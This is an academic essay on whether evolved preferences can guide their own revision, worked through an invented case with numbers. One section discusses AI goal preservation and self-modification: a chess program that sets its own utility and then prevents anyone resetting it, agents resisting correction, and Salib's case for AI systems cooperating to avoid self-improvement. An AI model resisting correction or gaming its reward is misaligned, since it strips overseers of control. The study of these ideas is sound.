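# Can evolved values guide their own improvement?

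## Evolved preferences and the problem of improving them

A preference is a disposition to rank one outcome above another, such as tea above coffee, a quiet job above a well-paid one, or the survival of one's children above nearly everything else. Preferences include both passing desires and lifelong values. They change over a lifetime, mostly without planning, but sometimes a person sets out to change them. A smoker may try to get rid of a craving, or someone who finds exercise dull may try to come to like it. When an agent deliberately changes its own preferences, or the rules by which it makes decisions, this is called self-modification.

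To improve its preferences, an agent needs a way to tell better ones from worse ones. It ranks things by its preferences, so the most obvious standard is the same preferences it is trying to evaluate. If it relies on them, it will reject nearly every change to what it most deeply wants, because an agent that stops wanting something usually ends up with less of it. To avoid this, it has to find another standard and a reason to trust it.

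This difficulty doesn't arise for instrumental preferences, which are preferences for something as a means to something else. A patient who wants a pill only to cure headaches will stop wanting it on learning that it does nothing. The patient still dislikes headaches, and that dislike is the standard for judging whether the pill is worth wanting. A final preference is a preference for something for its own sake, so an agent can judge it only by their other final preferences.

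Evolution adds a second worry. People want many things for their own sake, such as sweet food, sex and company, probably largely because wanting them helped their ancestors reproduce. These wants are evolved preferences. Some people are too quick to trust them because a very long process of trial and error produced them, and others are too quick to distrust them because nothing in that process tracked whether the people who had them lived well. Looking at how selection produces wants helps show why.

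### Why organisms want things at all

An animal can manage well without ranking its options. In *The Descent of Preferences*, the philosopher Spurrett (2018) gives the example of sea slugs, which eat almost anything and would eat their own eggs, except that while laying them they release a hormone that shuts down eating. The slug leaves its eggs alone without ever weighing them against other food.

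Switches like this take few resources, but they allow no trade-offs. An animal that put the smallest gain in safety ahead of any amount of food would starve with plenty of food nearby if it smelled even a faint trace of a predator. Spurrett argues that preferences are worth the resources they take when an animal can put the same muscles to many uses and the drawbacks and benefits of each use keep changing. For example, drinking at a watering hole with a predator nearby takes energy and time, exposes the animal to danger, and keeps it from doing other things, while the value of the drink depends on how thirsty the animal is. If its nervous system scores the options on one common scale, the animal can pick the better option more often. He cites experiments in which monkeys chose between two targets by moving their eyes and were rewarded with juice. Before each choice, activity in the neurons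 that control the eye movement varied with the reward the monkey could expect from it.

Spurrett uses "preference" in a narrower sense than usual, for states that need not be conscious and that some insects plausibly have. He claims that selection will favour preferences only where their benefits outweigh the resources needed to build and run them. The resulting systems are compromises. For instance, nervous systems tend to register quantities relative to a shifting baseline, so adding a poor third option can shrink the difference they represent between two good ones.

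Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Selection favours whatever leads to more offspring, yet the human utility function includes many other things, such as food. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) argue that this is because a creature that wanted only offspring, and treated food purely as a means, would lack information.

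In their model an individual takes an action x in a state of the world σ, and the two together determine fitness, y = φ(x, σ), which they count in offspring adjusted for quality. Two kinds of information bear on σ. The first, s, consists of regularities that held over evolutionary time, such as the fact that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The individual does not know s. The second, t, is local: where the prey is today, how strong it looks. The best action for reproduction, x*(s, t), maximises the expected value of y given both. A creature that wanted only offspring could do no more than maximise the expected value of y given t, and would often choose badly. The remedy is to build the missing information into the wants themselves:

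U = y + α(x, s)

Here α is an extra liking or disliking for the action. Rayo and Robson assume, among other things, that returns diminish and that higher signals go with higher states. They prove that an individual who knows only t and maximises expected U will then choose x*(s, t).

An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the honey in a tree would on average add 0.3 to a forager's number of offspring, and the risk of the climb would subtract 0.1. She judges the risk correctly, but she knows nothing about nutrition and estimates the benefit of the honey at 0.05. If she wants only offspring, she calculates 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 and doesn't climb. If she also has a taste for honey worth 0.25, her total is 0.20, which matches the true net benefit of 0.3 − 0.1, and she climbs. The taste works as a final preference, so she would even give up some expected offspring for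 more honey.

Rayo and Robson write of "Nature" choosing the utility function, but they say this is a metaphor for a process of trial and error that they do not model. Their theorem describes what well-designed preferences could look like, but it does not show whether selection ever produced them.

### Fitness, wants and what is good for the eater

Fitness is expected reproductive success. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Symons (1990) follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating it as a property of a design, measured by how many offspring animals with that design would have on average. He also argues that no brain could run on the single instruction to have as many offspring as possible, just as no chess program could play with only the rule "win". A chess program needs rules about pieces and squares, and an animal needs dispositions towards particular foods, mates and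 dangers.

People still treat reproduction as the hidden aim of everything an organism does. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, trace this mistake to the habit of explaining things by purposes, which works well for understanding other people but gets applied where it doesn't belong, as when physicists say that a muon "wants" to decay. They argue that an organism carries out the programs it inherited, and that doing so promotes reproduction only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the ways relevant to those programs.

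Tooby and Cosmides's best example comes from the Israeli kibbutz. Humans appear to have a mechanism that dampens sexual interest between people who spent their first years in close contact. Among ancestral foragers those people were mostly siblings, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. Kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups, and as adults these children had no sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides see no need to look for a reproductive advantage in this outcome, because the mechanism was responding to early contact as it always does, only here the children were unrelated.

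Family size is also evidence against the hidden aim. People in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could, and Symons points out that they do so knowingly. Rayo and Robson cite the fall in fertility that accompanied rising incomes. A defender of the hidden aim can reply that fewer children with better prospects might leave more descendants. That would have to be shown case by case, and evidence about the effects of small families would still not show that parents were aiming at descendants.

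The taste for sugar and fat shows that what raises fitness, what an organism wants, and what is good for it can differ. According to *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, calories were scarce and their supply uncertain in the Palaeolithic, and these conditions probably favoured the evolution of both a preference for energy-dense food and the capacity to store the surplus as body fat. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that even newborns respond to sweetness with pleased expressions and sucking. This want now conflicts strongly with health advice. The same paper reports that only 9% of children and 19% of adults in the United Kingdom meet the recommendation on free sugars. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* links the resulting overconsumption to obesity and diabetes, and similarly links fat to blood lipids and salt to blood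 pressure.

Biologists call it mismatch when a trait that suited the ancestral environment does worse in the present one. In the forager's sum, the 0.25 that her taste adds in favour of honey reflects the world of her ancestors. In a supermarket, her taste would still add 0.25 to every sweet thing on the shelf, even where more sugar adds nothing to her prospects or harms them. Symons counts an environment as novel if even one feature that matters to an adaptation has moved outside its historical range. He adds that the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone today, since the term refers to what selection did in the past.

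Mismatch can be overused as an explanation. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* argues that ancestral scarcity does not fully explain unhealthy eating, and treats food preferences as the product of genes, environment and culture together. Someone deciding whether to weaken a sweet tooth should not assume that Palaeolithic conditions explain all of it.

The three things can diverge in other ways. Artificial sweeteners, another of Spurrett's examples, set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The drinker gets the sweet taste without the calories that led selection to favour it, and may be better off. Tobacco is a more harmful example. Symons draws on a 1985 account by Bailey of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest. About half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals there. Some would walk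 four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk home the same day for enough to last twelve hours. Smoking damaged their health and kept them poor. A strong want is therefore weak evidence that satisfying it benefits the person, and equally weak evidence that it ever helped anyone's ancestors.

Health is only a rough proxy here for what is good for the eater, since a person may reasonably prefer a shorter life with cake in it. How far a person's good depends on their own attitudes is disputed, and the answer affects which standards are available for judging whether their preferences have improved.

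### Two meanings of "optimal"

Someone who says that present preferences are already optimal may be making either of two claims.

The first claim is that evolved preferences score best by their own measure. Because preferences rank outcomes rather than themselves, one has to work out what life would follow from having each possible set of preferences, then score those lives by the preferences the person has now. The claim is that keeping the present set leads to the highest score. The usual argument for it is that people pursue what they want and tend to get more of it than people who want something else. This argument doesn't depend on biology, so it applies equally to a craving that someone picked up last year. An Efe smoker's craving, taken alone, would rank a life without tobacco as a poor one, but that is no reason to think the craving is good.

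The second claim is that selection designed the preferences well. In Rayo and Robson's exact version, a utility function is optimal if it leads the individual to the fitness-maximising action x*(s, t) whatever the values of s and t. Because this claim is about history, it needs evidence about ancestral conditions. Tooby and Cosmides require the trait to fit a recurring problem so closely that chance or a side effect of another adaptation is an unlikely explanation. Evidence that met this standard would show only that the preference once served reproduction.

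Whether selection designed a preference and whether a person has reason to keep it are separate questions. A smoker may have reason, by his own lights, to keep his craving, even though selection never designed anyone to want tobacco. A man may also have reason to lose a sweet tooth that selection did design. Suppose he cares far more, for its own sake, about living to see his grandchildren grow up. If losing his taste for sugar would lengthen his life, then his present preferences, taken as a whole, favor losing it. Cases like his are easy because he can evaluate one final preference by another. The hard cases arise when the preference up for change is itself among the weightiest the person has.

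### Mara's case

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. Mara cares about two things for their own sake: rank, meaning how far she stands above the people around her, and friendship. Each runs from 0 to 10. Her satisfaction with a life is

0.6 × rank + 0.4 × friendship.

An available treatment would weaken her wish to outrank others, changing the weights to 0.2 for rank and 0.8 for friendship. She would then compete less and spend more time with her friends.

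| | Rank | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Weight now | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight after treatment | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Her life without treatment | 8 | 3 |
| Her life with treatment | 2 | 8 |

By her present weights, her life without treatment scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0. This score measures how fully her life gives her what she wants, which may differ from how happy she feels. The treatment would change both her life and the formula that scores it, so we can't assume that a point is worth the same under both formulas.

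Writers on human evolution often explain a wish like Mara's as an evolved drive, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence about sugar. Symons lists status-seeking among the basic human adaptations, but calls the passage literary description rather than a testable hypothesis. *Too Materialistic to Get Married and Have Children?* suggests that signalling one's status may have been manageable in a village of 100 to 150 people, and that modern materialism may be a mismatch. Rayo and Robson derive a "keeping up with the Joneses" effect from their model, but this does not show that selection gave Mara a taste for beating her colleagues. It is safest to treat the evolutionary story about her wish as plausible but unproven, and to check whether each standard's verdict would change if the story were false.

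Mara, or anyone advising her, could judge the treatment first by her current preferences and then by the preferences she would have afterwards. If those disagree, she might ask whether selection had already set her wish for rank about right. She could then consider what she would endorse after examining the wish and its origins, and what she would want if she were fully informed or reasoned without error. Last, she could apply a standard that does not depend on her attitudes at all. This order starts from what Mara already has and adds more contestable assumptions only when the simpler standards leave her case unsettled.

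## Judging a change by present preferences

The simplest way to judge a change in an agent's preferences is the present-preference rule, which uses the preferences the agent has before the change. The agent predicts how things would go with and without the change, scores both futures by what it wants now, and accepts the change only if the future with the change scores higher. How satisfied it would feel afterwards counts only to the extent that it already wants satisfaction.

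People make most of their other decisions by their present preferences. Someone choosing between two jobs, for example, weighs them by what they want at the time. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper about when it is rational to change one's desires, presents the case for treating a choice that would change the chooser like any other choice, but then rejects that case. Expected utility theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, using the chooser's current values.

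### Why the rule blocks nearly every change

When the change concerns a final preference, an agent that follows this rule will almost always refuse. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent scores every option, including a change to its final preferences, by the final preferences it has now.
2. After the change, the agent will act on its new preferences.
3. An agent acting on the new preferences will serve the present ones less well than an agent still acting on the present ones.
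4. Nothing else about the change makes up for that loss.
5. So the change scores lower than no change, and the agent rejects it.

The premise that does most of the work is that acting on new preferences serves the old ones less well, and a short derivation supports it. Let U be the agent's present utility function and V the one it would have after the change. Suppose it can choose among the same courses of action either way. If it keeps U, it picks the course a that scores highest on U. If it switches to V, it picks the course b that scores highest on V. Since no available course beats a on U,

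U(a) ≥ U(b).

The two sides are equal only if b is also one of the best courses of action according to U. Otherwise, the agent gives up something it now wants by switching.

The derivation relies on several assumptions. The agent has the same options whichever preferences it has. Its preferences affect the world only through what it does, so nobody else reacts to them. It cares only about what happens, not about which preferences it has. Storing and using U takes no more effort than storing and using V. And the agent has a single function U to begin with. If any of these is false, the agent may have reason to accept a change.

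All of them hold in the case of Mara, as it stands, who must decide whether to have her wish for rank weakened. By her present weights, her life with the treatment scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and her life without it scores 6.0, so she refuses. Better friendships would not change her mind, because even a perfect 10 would raise the treated life only to 5.2. She would also have to keep more of her rank, about 4.7 with friendship at 8, to break even.

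She could also compete less without any treatment and live the life with rank 2 and friendship 8. She doesn't, because she prefers the life she has. From her present point of view, the treatment would make her choose a life she now turns down. The scores don't depend on where her wish for rank came from. They would still be 6.0 and 4.4 if she had picked it up at a competitive school and selection had played no part.

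### Goal preservation in artificial agents

The best-known versions of this argument come from work on artificial agents, which might be able to rewrite their own programs. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to tend to protect their utility functions from modification unless someone explicitly counteracted this tendency.

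Omohundro starts from the fact that self-modification has lasting effects. A system that makes its algorithms more efficient will do better at everything from then on, while one that accidentally alters its goals will do worse from then on, judged by the goals it started with. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk based on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to want to burn them. The agent would then work against everything it used to want. The example also makes the rule appealing, because most people would want the book lover to resist.

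Omohundro argued informally. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave a proof for a simple class of agents. He wanted to know whether an agent whose utility function kept it from deceiving itself might rewrite that function and deceive itself after all. In his model, a policy is a rule that takes the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and selects both the next action and the policy to use afterwards. An agent can therefore modify itself at every step. The value of a policy π after a history h is

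v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′).

Here u(h) is the utility of the history so far, a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π selects, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later utility less weight. When the agent doesn't know what it will observe next, it averages over the possible observations, weighted by their probability. At each step it picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value.

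Hibbard proved that this agent never changes its policy. If switching to another policy after some history were strictly better, the other policy would have to do strictly better after at least one possible next observation. But at that point the original policy would pick the combination with the highest value available, so nothing could do better. The proof assumes that γ stays constant, that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes only for a strict improvement. It also depends on the present-preference rule, expressed mathematically as using the same u to score every future, whichever policy the agent would be running in it.

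### Foresight and the choice of yardstick

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when Hibbard's conclusion fails. They modelled two kinds of self-modification. An agent can change its policy, which directly alters how it will act, or its utility function, which alters how it will act by giving it a new goal. In both models, the agent can make any modification at any time. They compared three ways the agent could evaluate the future.

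| Type of agent | Scores each future moment by | Expects later actions to come from | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have at that moment | either its present or its modified policy | seeks it |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present utility function | its modified policy | avoids harmful changes |

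A hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a utility function that returns the maximum score of 1 whatever happens. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The program can set its own utility to 1 forever by typing a command instead of a move. After that, it has no incentive to play well, only to prevent anyone from changing the setting back.

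An ignorant agent judges by the right goal but wrongly predicts that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It doesn't want to damage itself, but it also sees no reason to avoid a change that would. An ignorant Mara would expect to keep competing after the treatment, so she would give both futures 6.0 and have no preference between them. People make a similar mistake when they try an addictive drug and assume they will decide about the next dose as coolly as they did about the first.

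A realistic agent foresees that a modified self will act differently, and it scores the result by its present utility function. If the chess program were realistic, it would see that a future self with a guaranteed score of 1 would win fewer games, so it would leave its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will do equally well by its original utility function. This holds for every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard proved the weaker result that never self-modifying is one optimal policy, and he assumed that the agent breaks ties in favour of staying the same.

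"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what its modifications will do and judges the future by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means harmless to the goal the agent started with, and the paper admits that it is nearly a tautology that an agent meeting both conditions does well by that goal. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. The same rule would keep a person's final preferences in place, whether they were good or bad.

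### Changes that present preferences favour

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the same basic argument for preserving final goals, but also lists situations in which an agent would deliberately change them.

Two of the four situations he lists arise because other people respond to what an agent wants. An agent that loses good deals because potential partners don't trust it could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change. Mara might be in a similar position if her colleagues hold her back because they know she wants to outrank them, but would trust a treated Mara to lead the team. Her rank after treatment would then be 5 instead of 2, and by her present weights the treated life would score 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2. That is more than 6.0, so she would accept the treatment, partly for the sake of rank.

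This works only if her colleagues can tell that the change is real. Otherwise, she could get the same trust by hiding her ambition. The treatment would also have to be hard to undo, or they would expect her to reverse it once she had the job.

Omohundro gives a harsher example, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent might adopt a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it much worse off, and then show this desire to potential attackers. If the threat deters them, the agent is better off by its original preferences and never has to carry it out. If the threat fails, the agent will retaliate even though its earlier self would have thought this pointless. So whether the change serves the agent's original preferences depends on how likely the threat is to work.

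An agent may also change its goals because others care directly about what it wants. A son might try to learn to love music for its own sake because his mother hopes he will and he wants her to be happy. Bostrom adds that an agent might instead want to frustrate other people's preferences about its goals. He also mentions preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be someone who is moved by compassion.

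Another exception is a detailed part of a utility function that takes up memory or thought but will almost certainly never matter. The agent may do better without it. Suppose keeping it uses resources worth 0.02 units of utility, and it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a loss of 5 units. The expected benefit is 0.005 units, so the agent should drop it. Omohundro considers this case unlikely to matter much.

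These cases don't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues exclude them by assumption. In their model, an agent's observations cannot depend on how it has modified itself, so nobody can reward it for having different goals. Its utility function cannot refer to those modifications, and storing a goal takes no resources. These assumptions may be reasonable for a program working alone, but they are much less reasonable for people, who live among others trying to infer their goals.

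### Learning and becoming more capable

The rule also leaves an agent free to learn, and Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more. Hibbard explains why an agent that never modifies its policy can still improve its predictions. It chooses the model that best fits its past observations. It cannot judge a new way of predicting by looking ahead, because it would have to make that forecast with the old one. In his framework, an agent has no comparable record against which to check its final preferences, so it can only look ahead and judge a new goal by the old one.

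People often can't tell whether they want something for its own sake. Mara could ask herself whether she would still want to outrank others if it brought her no money, security or admiration. If she wouldn't, then she wanted rank only as a means. She was mistaken about herself when she gave it a weight of 0.6, so the score of 6.0 was wrong too. By correcting the weight, she would discover what she already wants. Bostrom suggests that people often seem happy to let their values drift partly because they don't know precisely what those values are.

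Evolved preferences make means and ends harder to tell apart. In Rayo and Robson's model, a taste can make up for information that an animal lacks. Suppose the forager, whose taste for honey adds 0.25 to the appeal of climbing a tree, learns all the relevant facts about nutrition and moves somewhere where honey would add only 0.05 to her expected number of offspring, while the climb would still subtract 0.1. She no longer needs the taste as a guide but still has it, so climbing scores 0.05 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.20, and staying on the ground scores 0. A treatment that removed the taste would keep her on the ground, and by her present preferences she would lose 0.20 at every tree. She would refuse it, even though she knows the taste now reduces her fitness.

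Becoming more capable also looks like a gain in means. Omohundro expects advanced AI systems to want to improve themselves for this reason, though only after studying themselves carefully. The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable version might want something else. He notes that his talk of what an AI system fears or wants can be read as a metaphor for how it would act. He defends three claims:

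1. An AI system that can improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself.
2. Such a system will probably recognise this danger before it knows how to avoid it.
3. Systems that want to avoid self-improvement could cooperate to prevent it.

Salib supports the first claim with the standard reasons for thinking that advanced AI could be dangerous to humans. Highly capable systems can have almost any goal, almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire power and resources, and it is hard to give a system exactly the goal one intends. A system that builds or becomes a more capable successor faces the same difficulties. It cannot solve them by copying the reward formula its designers used in training, because training may have taught it to value something that merely coincided with the reward. In an experiment he describes, a program was rewarded for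 opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training, keys were scarcer than chests, and the program learned to gather every key. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept gathering keys it could not use. Salib compares this with natural selection, which favoured fitness but produced people who want food and sex for their own sake.

For the second claim, he considers the order in which a system might become able to improve itself, recognise the danger, and make sure its successor shares its goals. He thinks the most likely of the six possible orders is that it will recognise the danger first and learn to control its successor's goals last, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has worked out how to control a successor's goals. In 2024 he found the same pattern in GPT-4, which could explain the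 danger but did not seem very good at machine learning research. He supports the claim about cooperation by noting that AI systems might be able to show one another their code, and that there might be very few of them. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the systems get to decide.

The best objection is that a risk of changed goals is not enough to make refusal rational, because the system also has to consider how much it could gain. Suppose that, by its present goals, staying as it is would be worth 10, an improved version with the same goals would be worth 100, and an improved version with different goals would be worth 0. The system should then improve itself unless the chance that its goals change is above 90%. It could lower the risk further by making small changes and testing each one. Salib himself points out that people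 are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones, and a system that expects this has less to lose by improving itself.

He does discuss safer ways for a system to improve itself. It could add faster hardware, but this might require something conspicuous, such as building a semiconductor factory, and running much faster might itself produce new goals. It could make exact copies of itself, but the copies would compete if each wanted to do the work personally. These are reasons a system might be careful, but they don't show that the risk would usually outweigh the gain, which his prediction of a plateau requires.

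### Agents without a fixed utility function

All of this assumes the agent has one utility function. Omohundro argues advanced systems will end up with one because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel without ending up better off, and other agents can exploit it. He thinks a system able to inspect itself will therefore try to remove its inconsistencies, including ones that nobody has yet exploited.

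The risk of being exploited gives people only a weak reason to become consistent. Bostrom points out that an agent whose probabilities don't add up can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but may lose very little if it never meets one or never bets. The same seems true of someone with slightly inconsistent preferences whom nobody is trying to exploit.

The blocking argument assumes that the agent scores every option by its present preferences. It fails for such people because they may have no single set of scores. Suppose Mara gives rank a weight of 0.6 at the office but only 0.3 at home with her friends, and gives the rest to friendship. At the office she scores the untreated life 6.0 and the treated one 4.4. At home she scores them 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5 and 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2. So she refuses the treatment at the office and wants it at home, and her answer changes when the weight on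 rank falls below about 0.45. The rule gives no way to choose between her weightings. It still works if all the weightings she moves between give the same answer, so someone advising her could check for that first.

Present preferences can also leave a choice open, and the rule is least restrictive where they give the least guidance. Someone who has always tried to be honest and kind may inherit a fortune and find that honesty and kindness don't settle which of two distant causes to support. She might adopt a new principle for choosing, and she needn't see it as a threat to her existing values, because they didn't rank the two causes. Those values still limit which principle she will accept, since she will probably reject or revise one that requires her to cheat her friends.

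### The childhood objection

*The Desire Machine* rejects the present-preference rule because it rules out many changes in desire that seem entirely appropriate. If each change is judged by the desires a person had before it, almost every change in what people want over a normal life is for the worse, and they should never have given up their childhood desires.

A defender might reply that the rule applies only to deliberate changes, and that children don't decide to grow out of their desires. But suppose a six-year-old could choose to take a pill that would keep her final preferences the same for life, and she understood what it did. The rule seems to imply that she should take it.

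A better reply is that a child may already want to grow up, and accept the changes involved. Bostrom discusses a similar case, in which people who don't particularly like children decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it arrives. He suggests that they may already want to become people who care about someone in that way, or may want the experience and social role of being a parent, which comes with a change of goals. This reply covers many ordinary cases. But a six-year-old probably wants adulthood as she imagines it, with no bedtime and unlimited sweets, rather than the final preferences she will actually have at forty. And if she didn't want to grow up at all, the defender would still have to tell her to take the pill.

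The defender can also accept the conclusion. On this view, adults who find it absurd are judging by adult preferences, so they naturally approve of adults, but the child's desires really were neglected. This position is consistent, but it treats a child who grows up and a book lover who becomes a book burner as the same kind of case, since both end up neglecting what they used to want. Anyone asking whether a change of values is an improvement wants to distinguish the two.

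Mara can't use the rule to judge whether her new preferences would be better ones to have, because her new weights of 0.2 and 0.8 never enter the sum. The only inputs are her old weights and the rank and friendship she would end up with. If a different treatment gave her a passion for collecting bottle tops, and she ended up with the same rank and equally good friendships among other collectors, that life would also score 4.4. The rule does measure what she would lose by her present preferences, and she has good reason to want that figure before she decides. But if she had grown up with the treated weights, the same rule would have led her to refuse a treatment that made her more competitive.

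## Judging a change by the preferences it would produce

Under the later-preference rule, an agent judges a change by the preferences they would have after it. Mara's post-treatment weights give her life with the treatment a score of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8, and her life without it a score of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0. So she should accept the treatment under this rule, although she should refuse it under the present-preference rule.

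| Weights used | Life without treatment | Life with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated (0.6 rank, 0.4 friendship) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Treated (0.2 rank, 0.8 friendship) | 4.0 | 6.8 |

One reason to side with the later preferences is that whoever has them will live with the result. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines a man called Erik whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at ninety for an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't by then, so his present taste for rollercoasters seems a poor reason to buy it.

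Erik's final preferences may not change. Perhaps he wants to enjoy himself at every age, and only what he enjoys changes. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers explaining every change of preference this way, but doubts that it works for someone deciding whether to adopt a child. That person may now prefer a life full of friends and volunteering, but know that as a parent they would prefer raising the child. It is hard to name one thing they want throughout that would explain both preferences.

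The later-preference rule also copes better with growing up, since adults mostly approve of having done so.

### Changes that pass in both directions

Suppose Mara has the treatment, and a year later the clinic offers to restore her old weights. Her old life scores 6.0 and her treated life 4.4 by the weights she would have after the restoration, so under this rule she should accept. Once her old weights are restored, the same rule implies that she should have the treatment again, so she would keep switching between the two. Under the present-preference rule, she would have kept whichever weights she started with.

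Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a similar difficulty. Someone must choose between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing the folk fiddle professionally in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they choose. If their later preferences determine which life is better, then the philosopher's life is better only if they become a philosopher. They would have to know which life they will choose before they could work out which they should choose, so those preferences can't help them decide.

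Pettigrew gives a more troubling case. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will have an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love the child so much that she would rather have that child than any other. Conceiving now is therefore acceptable under the later-preference rule. So is waiting, because she would love the other child too. Her later preferences don't help her choose, yet almost everyone thinks she should wait.

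### The desire machine

An agent choosing among possible changes needs a way to compare their results. *The Desire Machine*, which Paul Forrester published in the journal *Analysis* in 2024, describes a natural one. Suppose someone could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. Whichever desire they acquired, they would prefer the life in which they had it. But they would be far more likely to satisfy the desire to take up woodworking, so that seems the better one to acquire.

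If desires that are easier to satisfy are better, the best are those that the world already satisfies. Forrester imagines a machine that performs minor neurosurgery on people so that they desire everything that happens. They still live in the real world, unlike users of Robert Nozick's experience machine, who get a simulation of whatever they want. But they approve of every injustice they hear about, lose any motivation to change things, and sink into lethargy. Forrester takes it as clear that entering the machine would be bad for a person. Yet if people are better off the more their desires are satisfied, nobody could be better off than the machine's users.

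A surgeon could take Mara part of the way there by making her want only rank, giving it a weight of 1 and friendship a weight of 0. If her life stayed exactly as it is, with rank at 8 and friendship at 3, it would score 8.0 by her new weights. Her life with the original treatment would score 6.8 by the weights she would have then, and her life with no change scores 6.0 by her current weights. The surgery therefore scores highest, even though it improves nothing in her life and she would no longer mind losing her remaining friends. The full desire machine would make her want exactly a rank of 8 and a friendship of 3, so her life would score a perfect 10.

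Bricker's *Prudence* (2014, first published in 1980) accepts part of this way of thinking. Bricker's prudent person acts to get what he wants, has wanted or will want, and whenever possible makes himself want what he gets. Bricker leaves open whether this kind of prudence is rational, and the desire machine is a reason to doubt that it is.

The failure is easy to spot when the score rises and the life stays the same. Usually the life and the weights change together, which makes it much harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the lower standard. The answer depends on which change we count first, and the scores give no reason to prefer either order. Mara's original treatment raises her score from 6.0 to 6.8. If we change her weights first, the score drops to 4.0, and then her better friendships raise it to 6.8, so her new life seems to account for the whole gain. If we change her life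 first, the score drops to 4.4, and then her new weights raise it to 6.8, so the weights seem to account for all of it.

Comparing how well preferences would be satisfied also counts against raising one's standards. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, knows that writing her novel would give her higher literary standards, and that the novel would meet her present standards but not the higher ones. Whether or not she writes it, she will wish she had chosen otherwise. An agent that only wanted its preferences satisfied would avoid becoming a more demanding reader, even though many people would call higher standards an improvement.

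Forrester considers requiring new desires to cohere with old ones, but prefers to give more weight to satisfying a desire the more fitting that desire is. Both approaches depend on more than how well the later preferences are satisfied.

### Sour grapes

Even without surgery, people come to want what they can get. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable, made adaptive preferences a standard topic in philosophy. These are preferences that change because the old ones have become impossible to satisfy. Elster meant a process that happens without the person noticing, as opposed to deliberately learning to like what is available.

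Suppose Mara's employer demotes her and makes clear that she will never be promoted again. Over the next few years she stops caring much about rank, spends more time with her friends, and ends up with the same weights and the same life that the treatment would have given her. She would score that life 6.8, as she would after the treatment, so both histories get the same rating under the later-preference rule.

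The philosopher Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that a preference doesn't count for less merely because it adapted to what was available. Many ordinary cases fit this view. When a runner with failing knees comes to love swimming, her friends are glad and don't suspect her of fooling herself. The cases that trouble people usually have something else wrong with them. If a man learns to be content in a job where his employer cheats him, the cheating is wrong however he came to be content.

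If Dorsey is right, someone judging a change can't dismiss the later preferences just because they came from a lack of options, any more than if they came from natural selection. But the later-preference rule is still flawed, because under it the cheated employee's contentment is as acceptable as the swimmer's.

### Letting each self judge only its own life

Bykvist proposes a way to compare lives that gives the same answer before and after a change. One life is better for a person than another if she would want the first, while leading it, more than she would want the second while leading that one. He calls this thinking "diagonally" because, in a table like Mara's, it means comparing the top-left number with the bottom-right one. Untreated Mara gives her own life 6.0 and treated Mara gives hers 6.8, so the treated life is better. If she later considered restoring her old weights, she would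 compare the same two numbers and decline.

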